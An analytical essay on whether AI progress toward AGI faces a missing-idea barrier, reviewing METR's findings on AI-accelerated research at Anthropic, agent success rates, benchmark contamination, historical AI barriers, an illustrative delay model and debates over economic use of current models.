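METR researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, including results from unreleased models, and METR published their findings in November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but were very unsure of that figure.

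METR also looked for future obstacles and saw no sign of a major one in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress within 12 months. But it had little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

Unreleased models account for some of the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump at Mythos. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam says that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR, however,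 is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful.

Anthropic's progress was not slowing, whoever is right about the cause. More important for the question of a barrier, METR cautions that the index it used covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate improvement on other tasks.

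### Success rates on real research tasks

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes how OpenAI measured its agents' success at work its own researchers gave them. An AI classifier read the record of each session, estimated how long the task would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent succeeded and whether the researcher had to step in. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. The success rate rose between January and July, but among successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one intervention.

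An update in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gave success rates without human help for March and October. METR's formula can turn these into rough time horizons, if three hours stands for the two-to-four-hour tasks and six hours for the longer ones:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
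| Implied 50% horizon | About 54 minutes | About 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 17 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled every five months, not much slower than on benchmarks, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% result is less certain because it extrapolates from tasks of several hours to tasks of 15 minutes. But it agrees with Naam, who puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes and finds that it grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts had implied. In an earlier essay, Naam reported that even on tasks of under 15 minutes, agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time.

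Google published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, and Naam reads an 80% horizon of about nine minutes from it. The chart covers a single period, so it can't show a trend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* safety report (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some parts of the research were becoming automated.

Naam compares these figures with the Epoch index's prediction under the five-point rule. The prediction is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He concludes that benchmark charts badly mislead people about what AI can do in practice.

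Part of that gap comes from comparing two kinds of human time. METR says that its two-hour task would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, and that someone who already knew the project would be faster. According to Naam, METR put this difference at up to tenfold. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long an experienced researcher would take, a tenfold correction would reduce the gaps to about threefold and fourfold, or roughly two doublings. The prediction is also uncertain because it extends the five-point rule to models that METR's tasks can no longer measure.

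OpenAI's figures may also understate what the models can do. An agent might have succeeded if the researcher had not stepped in after ten minutes, and some requests are too vague for anyone to complete. Naam raised his OpenAI estimate to allow for vague or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools, but he had to guess how common they were. If such problems cause one short task in ten to fail regardless of the model, the 80% horizon could stay low even as AI improves.

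OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents as models improved. The rise from 23% to 46% understates progress if they handed over harder tasks, and overstates it if they learned which tasks agents do well. Testing each new model on the same set of real tasks would remove this uncertainty.

Even after these corrections, Naam has a good case that agents are much less dependable in ordinary research than their benchmark scores imply. His argument that progress is slow is weaker, because it depends on choosing 80% instead of 50%.

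### Flawed and contaminated tests

Landgrebe and Smith go further than Naam and argue that rising benchmark scores are not evidence of general ability. One of their main examples is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 after examining 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct programs. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official solutions, a sign of contamination (the presence of test answers in a model's training data), probably because the problems and their solutions had been public for years.

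Flawed tests lower models' scores, while contamination raises them. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, 16% of the set, so a perfect programmer who had never seen the official solutions might have scored only about 84%. Leading models scored near 80%, so a plateau at that level would have mostly reflected a limit in the test rather than in the models. Contamination can even let a model pass a faulty test by repeating the official solution.

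Landgrebe and Smith add that leading models scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer set that includes private code, at its release, though they acknowledge that its problems are also longer and harder. In another study they cite, researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess the missing option, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the test. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects contamination in every setting.

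Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks have a different weakness, because they seldom punish mistakes and never involve working with others. He also considers METR's sample of human workers too small and unrepresentative.

These are good reasons to distrust any single score, and Epoch has begun auditing benchmarks itself, but they explain the whole trend less well. OpenAI's researchers bring new problems to their agents every day, and the solutions are not in any training set, yet success on the longer tasks more than doubled in seven months. If the models had not improved, the work would have had to shift heavily towards easier problems to produce that increase.

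### Open mathematical problems

A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. The clearest cases are in mathematics, because a proof is either valid or not, whatever the model saw in training. A problem on a list of open questions may turn out to have an old, overlooked solution, but this is unlikely if the problem is famous.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that it said settles the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The result remains a claim until specialists have checked the proof, and Naam mentions it only as something OpenAI has reported. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The institute can award the prize only after publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians.

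In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by the same unreleased model, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every logical step. For these, a human reader mainly has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim and that the result is new. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

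If even a small share of these results are both correct and new, contamination cannot explain everything models do. Such results would also be evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail on material absent from their training data. But they would not rule out a barrier in work that no program can score.

### What a barrier would look like in the data

If present methods lack a necessary idea, scores should keep rising on tasks where developers can check the results, while some other ability stays flat however much developers spend on improving it. The spending matters because an ability can also stay flat when nobody has tried to improve it. A faulty test can also make an ability appear flat.

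Several measures of AI progress that had looked flat have since risen. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, its 80% time horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. Naam reports that when METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, it estimated a horizon of three to four hours. OpenAI has also published a history of how well its models predict text after pre-training alone. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz finds that this history shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and then a large improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. During the flat period, OpenAI made most of its progress through post-training and reasoning. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on little text. If the curve is accurate,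 anyone who took the flat period for a ceiling in 2025 would have been wrong within months.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a METR experiment that tested whether spending more on a model improves its results. Six models tried to shorten a small language model's training time, which volunteers had already cut by a factor of more than 20. Each run could spend up to $10,000. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that people needed about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 achieved no improvement that survived checking, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. Agents were more cost-effective than people only for budgets up to about $3,300 at best. Extra spending on a given model therefore has diminishing returns, but the limit rose when developers released better models.

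OpenAI's breakdown by type of work doesn't fit very well with the expectation that agents do better at work that is easier to check. Between August and October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. They succeeded at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models for users, although code is easier to check than a message to colleagues. The difference may come from how hard the particular tasks were. OpenAI has not published the same breakdown for an earlier period.

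Choosing what to research is a more plausible candidate for a ceiling. OpenAI staff said people were still better at this and credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. But some pre-training researchers had developed ideas for the successor in conversation with an agent. This evidence comes from interviews about two models, and no benchmark tracks the quality of research ideas over several years.

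Some everyday abilities also lag badly. The best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people, according to Stanford figures reported in R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*. But a low score at one time does not show that progress has stopped. On ARC-AGI-3, models' scores rose from under 1% to well over half within six months.

Continual learning is the strongest candidate for a theoretical barrier and comes closest to showing a ceiling, but it is also the ability with the least data. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for storing new long-term memories, although the overall score doubled between the two. That comparison covers only two models, and the second data point dates from 2025. Nobody has published a series that measures how much successive models improve at one job over months of practice, along with how much developers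 spent on the problem.

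## How long a barrier could delay AGI

If AGI needs continual learning or some other ability that depends on an idea nobody has had, it can't be built until somebody has that idea. AI researchers have met apparent barriers before, and two of the best-known date from around 1970. Both were real but narrower than people thought, and researchers took decades to get past them.

### Perceptrons, 1969 to 1986

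A perceptron is a simple neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that machines of this kind cannot do some tasks that look easy.

The usual example is "exclusive or" (XOR), where the machine should answer "yes" if exactly one of two switches is on. With weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> and a threshold θ, it has to meet four conditions:

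| Switches | Right answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Both off | No | 0 ≤ θ |
| Only the first on | Yes | *w*<sub>1</sub> > θ |
| Only the second on | Yes | *w*<sub>2</sub> > θ |
| Both on | No | *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least as large as θ, so the sum of the weights must exceed θ, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training cannot find any that do.

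Minsky and Papert proved a more general limit. Even if a perceptron has a set of fixed detectors, each looking at part of the input, it can tell whether an odd number of *n* switches are on only if at least one detector looks at all *n*. XOR is the same problem with two switches.

A second layer solves XOR. One unit switches on if at least one input is on, another if both are, and the output is "yes" when the first unit is on and the second is off. Researchers knew this in 1969, but they had no good way to train such a network, because a wrong answer doesn't show which of the earlier units caused it. Minsky and Papert wrote that they suspected adding layers would be sterile, but that the question deserved research. Many readers mistook this guess for part of the proof, and interest in neural networks faded, though the book was not the only reason.

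Backpropagation solves the training problem. It replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. It then uses calculus to work out how much each weight contributed to the error, going backwards layer by layer from the output, and training adjusts each weight to reduce the error. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying calculation in 1970 in work on rounding errors, and Paul Werbos developed a similar method in his 1974 doctoral thesis. The method became established only in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks trained this way form useful features in their inner layers.

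The barrier therefore lasted 17 years, although the mathematics was published after one year. Most of the delay was the time people took to connect a known calculation to a problem that many of them had given up on.

### The Lighthill report, 1973

In 1973, Britain's Science Research Council published a review of AI by the applied mathematician James Lighthill. He found that the field had fallen far short of its promises and blamed much of this on the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies with every extra step a program considers. A chess player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so a program looking four moves ahead has to consider 30<sup>4</sup>, or 810,000, sequences. Looking ten moves ahead, it has to consider about 590 trillion, which would take about 19 years at a million sequences a second.

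The council cut its support for AI at most British universities. Large-scale funding returned only with a government programme in 1983, during the boom in expert systems.

Lighthill's arithmetic was right, but a program doesn't have to examine every sequence. Once it finds that a move allows a strong reply, it can skip that move's other replies. In the best case, this reduces the ten-move search to about 49 million positions. Programmers already knew this method in 1973, so the remaining obstacle for chess was largely a resource limit. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 with special chips and a lot of hand-written chess knowledge.

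Go has around 250 legal moves a turn, and the same approach never came close to beating the best players. In 2016, 43 years after the report, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of them, Lee Sedol, using neural networks that had learned to judge positions and suggest promising moves. That was a new idea, or at least a new combination of ideas. Exhaustive search is still as hopeless in Go as it was in 1973, and researchers got past the barrier by finding a method that didn't need it.

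### What so few cases can tell a forecaster

These cases show that a missing idea can hold up a line of research for decades, and that a proof about one design may not apply to the next. But they are almost useless for estimating the average wait. If discovery is equally likely in every year of waiting, two waits of 17 and 43 years, which average 30, give a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 250 years for the true average.

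Even those two numbers depend on when a barrier is considered to have ended. The perceptron barrier lasted one year if it ended with Linnainmaa's publication, and 43 if it ended when neural networks won at image recognition in 2012, by which time they had far more data and faster chips. The choice of cases also biases the estimate, because histories rarely cover obstacles that were removed within months, and problems that are still open have no end date to count.

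AI research now has many more people and much more computing power than in 1973, which should shorten any delay from a barrier. But the easy ideas may already have been found. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort.

### What forecasters expect

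In the best-known survey question about a barrier, about 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published the results in March 2025. About two-thirds of the 475 respondents were academics.

That strongly supports the view that something is missing, but it can't be used to estimate the delay, because a respondent who expected the missing idea within a year would give the same answer as one who expected it in a century. It is also unclear what counted as a current approach, since reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning were very new at the time. The respondents also answered before scores rose sharply on ARC-AGI and FrontierMath.

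Other forecasts give dates for AGI but do not cover the effect of a barrier. AI Impacts, a research group, ran the 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, questioning 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Erdil and Barnett, then researchers at Epoch AI, compared their own forecasts in a 2025 podcast. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave his view in an October 2025 interview, which Willison (2025) summarises in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

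| Forecaster and date | What has to happen | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Ege Erdil, 2025 | One system can do any job that someone could do remotely | About 2055 |
| Andrej Karpathy, October 2025 | An agent can work like an employee or intern | About 2035 |
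| Metaculus, early 2026 | A system meets the site's criteria, which include robotics | About 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | A system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is at the early end of the forecasts. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, by the end of 2027 AI completes software tasks that would take a person more than a year. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration METR found at Anthropic puts events several months ahead of that scenario. Naam thinks the scenario overestimates by more than a hundredfold the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Both could be right, because Mowshowitz is comparing the scenario with the speed of progress on benchmarks and Naam is comparing it with the present reliability of agents.

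Erdil explained why impressive results in mathematics had not persuaded him that AGI was close. Computers needed about 100,000 times as much effective computation, counting both better software and faster hardware, to improve from club player to world champion at chess. Human brains differ far less than that, so he inferred that evolution never optimised people for chess. It probably did heavily optimise abilities that nearly everyone shares, such as handling objects or adapting a plan when something goes wrong, so these should be harder to reproduce. He saw much slower progress on them. For example, a Claude model that had read many guides to a Pokémon game still needed about 72 hours to get out of one cave.

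That example is outdated, since the best models now do well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. The general argument is still reasonable for long jobs in changing conditions, where there is less evidence. Barnett, who shared some of Erdil's reasoning, still expected AI to gain the relevant abilities within 10 to 15 years or sooner.

Erdil and Barnett also discussed a warning sign in Erdil's forecasting record. In late 2023 he expected a system that could do any remote job to take 40 years, and about eighteen months later he said 30. He had been too pessimistic about mathematics and about AI companies' revenue. Barnett asked why someone who keeps revising in one direction doesn't make the whole revision at once. Erdil replied that he had not revised often enough to show a bias. That is a fair defense for one person but a weaker one for forecasters as a group. The median forecast for when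 machines could do every task moved 13 years closer between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys.

A few people have estimated how long it will take to solve continual learning. Amodei's estimate is one or two years, and Patel gives even odds of a solution by 2032. Karpathy expected a longer wait of about a decade, but for a list of problems that also included weak computer use. These are guesses by well-informed people, but they suggest that even those who take the problem seriously expect it to take years rather than generations.

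### An illustrative model of the delay

A simple calculation shows what a possible barrier does to a forecast. The numbers in it are assumptions chosen for illustration, not estimates.

Suppose that without a barrier, AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year of waiting, with a median wait of 5 years. Now add a 30% chance that somebody must first solve a missing problem, which takes 15 years on average and is also equally likely to end in any year. The ordinary 5-year-median wait starts only after that. The probability that AGI has still not arrived after *t* years is then

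$$P(T>t) = 0.7\,e^{-\lambda t} + 0.3\,\frac{\lambda e^{-\mu t} - \mu e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda - \mu}$$

where λ = ln 2 / 5 ≈ 0.139 is the yearly rate of arrival without a barrier and μ = 1/15 is the yearly rate of solving the problem. The first term covers the case with no barrier, and the second the case where both waits have to pass.

| Assumptions | Median wait | 90th percentile | Chance of waiting over 20 years |
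|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 5 years | 17 years | 6% |
| 30% chance of a barrier lasting 15 years on average | 7.5 years | 28 years | 18% |
| 30% chance of a barrier lasting 30 years on average | 8.1 years | 42 years | 24% |
| 60% chance of a barrier lasting 15 years on average | 11.7 years | 37 years | 29% |

The 30% chance of a barrier adds only two and a half years to the median wait for AGI, but it adds eleven to the 90th percentile and triples the chance of waiting more than 20 years. Doubling the barrier's average length hardly changes the median. Someone who takes the barrier seriously can therefore give nearly the same median date as someone who dismisses it, and a survey that asks only for that date will miss most of their disagreement.

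The model assumes that no other useful work happens until the missing problem is solved, which makes its estimates longer. If both kinds of work proceed in parallel, the median is 6.9 years and the 90th percentile is about 23. The model also assumes that nobody can tell when a solution is getting close, which fits an unexpected discovery better than steady engineering.

In this model, ten years without AGI raises the probability that there is a barrier from 30% to 56%, because without one, AGI would usually have arrived by then.

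### Whether AI could find the missing idea

Unlike researchers in 1969, today's researchers have AI to help them. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research Claude carries out. Its models, which made the ratings, rated Claude as "leading" 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Naam notes that Anthropic's chart shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of tasks, but completing none autonomously.

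METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence that AI help with research speeds up progress. Anthropic's pace of progress rose 1.9-fold on the company's internal version of the Epoch index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributed the increase mainly to AI. Infobae reports that METR thinks earlier growth could have been unusually slow, so the comparison may overstate the increase.

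Staff reported much larger gains in their own productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported with an earlier model a few months before. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence. If the twelvefold figure were roughly right and progress had only doubled, something other than staff time, such as computing power for experiments, would be limiting the company.

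In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thinks it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He also summarised METR as finding that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. Overcoming a theoretical barrier would require contributions of that kind.

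Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's help could make progress sustain its own acceleration, with no growth in staff or computing power. Better AI speeds up research, research improves algorithms, and better algorithms improve the AI. The loop sustains an acceleration if

$$\text{return to research} \times r \times 6.5 > 1$$

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The 6.5 is how many points a model gains on the Epoch index when effective computation grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.7. The remaining quantity, *r*, is how much each extra point raises research productivity, and it has to exceed about 15%.

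To estimate *r*, they take a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic staff reported in spring 2026 and spread it over the 16 points the models had gained since early 2025, which gives 9% per point. The product is then about 0.6, so progress would gradually slow if staff and computing power stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but they also think *r* is rising. Naam thinks the loop is much weaker, with only a fifth to a tenth of the strength it needs to sustain itself. AI can still shorten the wait for a missing idea without reaching this threshold, because it only has to make the search faster.

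Speeding up one part of the search may not help with another. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system whose cost has two parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part accounts for half the cost, making one ten times cheaper makes the whole system only 1.8 times cheaper, and even reducing that part's cost to zero would only double efficiency. Progress is fast at first, then stalls because AI can't improve the other part. They expect agents to help most with work whose results take few resources to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with new architectures, where each test takes many. Experiments took about 90% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024, so if AI produced many more ideas, a shortage of chips would soon delay testing them.

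A harder objection is that systems lacking an ability may be unable to find the idea that supplies it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that agents could keep raising benchmark scores while remaining poor at the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new surroundings. An agent that forgets everything it learned when a session ends would struggle to spend two years on one hard problem. Cunningham and colleagues reply that an agent trying to raise a benchmark score might find a method for updating its weights during use, which would turn narrow progress into broad progress.

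The objection is weaker than it sounds, because an inventor doesn't need the ability the invention provides. No programmer on the Deep Blue team could beat the world champion. Continual learning is also fairly easy to score in a small experiment, since a researcher can train a model on one task after another and measure what it forgets, as in the SEAL experiments. Agents are getting good at searching for methods that can be tested this way. The history of backpropagation is encouraging too, because the missing calculation was already in print, and a system trained on most of the technical literature might find such a connection sooner than people did.

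Deciding which searches are worth doing is harder to automate. In an Anthropic comparison cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But picking the better next step in a project is easier than recognizing that a whole field has been taking the wrong approach, as neural network researchers had to do in the 1970s.

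In the illustrative model, this uncertainty matters mainly for the long waits. If AI doubles the speed of ordinary work but doesn't help find the missing idea, the median wait falls from 7.5 years to 4 and the 90th percentile from 28 to 21. If AI also halves the wait for the idea, the median is still nearly 4 years, but the 90th percentile falls to 14.

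## Two views of what today's systems could do without further progress

If a missing idea delays AGI by ten or twenty years, firms will spend those years using systems much like today's. Some observers expect firms to keep finding large new uses for them throughout that period. Others expect firms to run out of new uses early, because most jobs require abilities that the models lack.

### The case for years of new uses

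Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School, wrote in June 2026 that existing models would inevitably bring large changes over five or more years "even if AI development stops". That September, he wrote in *The Overhang* (Mollick, 2026) that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 could already transform large parts of the economy, and that people were barely using what the models could do.

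Mollick's evidence comes mostly from his own projects. He asked Fable 5.1 to reconstruct the library of the Italian novelist Umberto Eco in 3D. The model found no floor plan, so it worked from a dozen videos, photographs of the bookcases and two catalogues. It identified about 5,000 books, placed them among 27,000 shelf slots and marked each one as certain, a guess or unknown. Mollick thinks this would have taken people weeks. He also didn't know that Astra could operate Blender, a complicated 3D modelling program, until it did so without his asking.

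These are hobby projects, and Mollick admits they contain plenty of flaws. He chose them himself, knew enough to see where the AI had gone wrong, and asked for better versions. He claims the models can do weeks of work "when properly guided and harnessed", which is a claim about what a knowledgeable person can do with AI and doesn't imply that a firm could do without that person.

OpenAI's managers also say that people don't make full use of AI. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* quotes Fidji Simo, then head of products, as saying that models can do far more than most people experience. Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026) reports that the company's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, thinks employees give AI tasks that are either too small, such as a web search, or far too big. Both have an interest in blaming disappointing results on the customer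 rather than the product.

### Four sources of further use

Some growth would come from people and firms that do little with AI today. Osborne reports that, among more than 70 countries with the heaviest ChatGPT use, some draw on three times as much of the models' "thinking capabilities" per person as others, and that income alone does not explain the gap. Differences within companies are also large. In *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026), executives describe teams of two or three people who have become ten to a hundred times more productive within a year. Nobody measured those gains, and a team's best project may not be typical. But if some teams have become even ten times more productive, their colleagues could gain a lot from the same models.

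Better harnesses can also make a fixed model more useful. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that Claude Opus 4.5 became compelling in late 2025 more because Anthropic changed the Claude Code harness than because of the model's release. In his view, AI companies would benefit from a slowdown because it would give them time to close the gaps that fast progress has opened (Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*). He has become less sure that a model's developer has to build the harness. He built one himself, with difficulty, and Microsoft's chief executive told him that the company runs models from several developers in a single harness. So this kind of improvement could continue even if every leading developer stopped work.

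In Thompson's example, the model and the harness changed at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are a cleaner comparison because only the harness differed. But ARC-AGI-3 tests systems on short games, and few jobs resemble those.

Cheaper inference would make it profitable to use models for tasks they can already do. It would also make models more reliable wherever a program can check the result, because they could make more attempts. If a model succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, two attempts will produce at least one success 75% of the time, and four attempts about 94%. This works for code with automated tests, but less well for a logo, because somebody has to look at every version.

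Finally, developers could train models on new tasks with known methods. Bricken's forecast of automation within five years relies on this. His full statement on the podcast is more conditional than its familiar opening suggests. He assumes that white-collar tasks are valuable enough to justify the cost of training and that data on them is "sufficiently easy to collect". He also grants, for the sake of argument, that models are very uneven and lack general intelligence.

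A stall would make this kind of training more attractive. Suppose an insurer pays $1 million to train a model on its own claims and saves $50,000 a month, so that it needs 20 months to recover the cost. If a better general model makes the specialised one obsolete after six months, the insurer has lost $700,000. If progress has stopped, everything it saves after month 20 is profit. Developers could then specialise a model in stages, for example by training it on legal work, then on one country's law, and then on the documents of one large firm.

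In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz points out that employers already invest this much in people. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and several years of residency, and many other employees cost more than they bring in at first. Few firms have spent anything comparable on fitting an AI system to one role, because the next model might make the effort unnecessary.

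The four sources differ in which kind of stall they would survive:

| Source of further use | Frozen models | Frozen methods |
|---|---|---|
| People and firms that do little with AI today | Remains | Remains |
| Better harnesses | Remains | Remains |
| Cheaper inference | Remains, through cheaper chips and more efficient software | Remains, and developers can also train small models to imitate large ones |
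| Training on new tasks | Ends | Remains, if the task is worth the cost of training |

### Patel's case that missing abilities hold use back

Patel rejects the common claim that today's AI systems would change the economy more than the internet did, even if all progress stopped. Large companies have not rebuilt their work around language models. In his experience, it is hard to get normal, humanlike work out of the models, and he thinks this is the reason, rather than stodgy management.

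He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools for his podcast. He wanted models to turn automatic transcripts into readable text, pick out clips to post online, and write essays with him passage by passage. These tasks should suit a language model because they are short, self-contained and text-only. He rated the results five out of ten. Claude 4 Opus could rewrite a transcript, but he still hired a person to do it, because the person would learn his preferences and improve.

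His estimate that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear rests on this experience. He thinks that without further progress, today's systems would automate many tasks but few jobs, because they cannot build up context as an employee does.

Patel's experience with one kind of work is weak evidence for a claim about all office jobs. Mowshowitz thinks Patel could have got much further. If a few corrected paragraphs are enough for a model to pick up Patel's style within a session, he could start every session with a collection of those corrections. If Claude Code removes an optimisation because it has forgotten the reason for it, a comment in the code could record the reason. Both fixes need only the existing model, though Mowshowitz had not tested the second. He also expects firms to reorganise work around what models do well, whereas Patel looks for a model that fits into an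 existing job.

Greenblatt also thought a little training would fix the podcast tasks, but he agreed with Patel that mass automation of white-collar work was unlikely without further progress. His reason was different. In his reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he said the main obstacle for most useful tasks was that models were poor agents or became confused, which better notes would not fix. He noted that they could not match a programmer who had three hours for a job. Agents have improved much since then, so his reason now applies to fewer tasks, though Patel's may still apply to most jobs.

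### Whether models are already good enough

Dean Ball also objects that people have been calling models good enough since GPT-4 and have so far been wrong. Ball works for OpenAI, which profits from demand for better models. The page for his *The Silent Consensus* (2026) lists him as the company's Head of Strategic Futures.

Data from his employer, OpenAI, are consistent with his view. Its paper *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that business users sent three times as many requests to large reasoning models in December as they had seven months earlier. Use of the best models also grew faster where those models had made larger gains on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. One would expect this if a lack of ability had been limiting use. But the correlation could also arise if OpenAI improved its models most in the kinds of work where demand was already growing.

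Ball's objection also doesn't show that the older models had little use left. A firm that drops GPT-4 for a better model may have been using only a small part of what GPT-4 could do. The switch shows that upgrading was easier or more profitable than redesigning the firm's work around the old model. If progress stalled, the firm would have no better model to switch to, and redesign would be its only option.

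Demand for better models may not grow forever. Colin Raffel, a machine learning researcher, compares them with supersonic airliners, which halved the time of an Atlantic crossing but cost too much to build and fly (Raffel, in *When will language models be good enough?*). If customers decide that further improvement isn't worth its price, progress could stall without any scientific barrier, and most of them would have little reason to mind.

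### How much of the dispute is about the kind of stall

Bricken's and Patel's forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because Bricken assumes that only methods stop advancing, while Patel starts from models that stop advancing too. Mollick's case requires no new training, so he could be right about existing models even if Bricken is wrong about what current methods can achieve.

The apparent conflict also arises partly because the two writers assume progress stops at different dates. Patel's "today" was June 2025, when Claude 4 Opus was among the best models, while Mollick was writing about models released more than a year later. Patel's 25% figure is therefore not an estimate for the systems of late 2026, which he had not seen.

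The remaining disagreement is about jobs. Patel grants that AI can do many tasks but doubts that it can be an employee. Even so, a firm using it might need fewer employees. Suppose a model can do 60% of the work of each of ten insurance clerks, and checking its output takes a quarter of the time the work itself would take. Each clerk's load falls to 40% plus 15%, or 55% of what it was, so six clerks can do the work of ten even though the model could not replace any one of them. If the model can do only 30% of the work, the load falls to 77.5% and the firm needs eight clerks. The share of jobs lost could therefore be above or below a quarter even if Patel's premise is right.

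The arithmetic assumes that the remaining clerks can take over each other's work. That will be difficult if each clerk knows things about their own customers that nobody has written down, the sort of knowledge Patel has in mind. The arithmetic also assumes that the firm wants no more work done than before, but demand often rises when work becomes cheaper.

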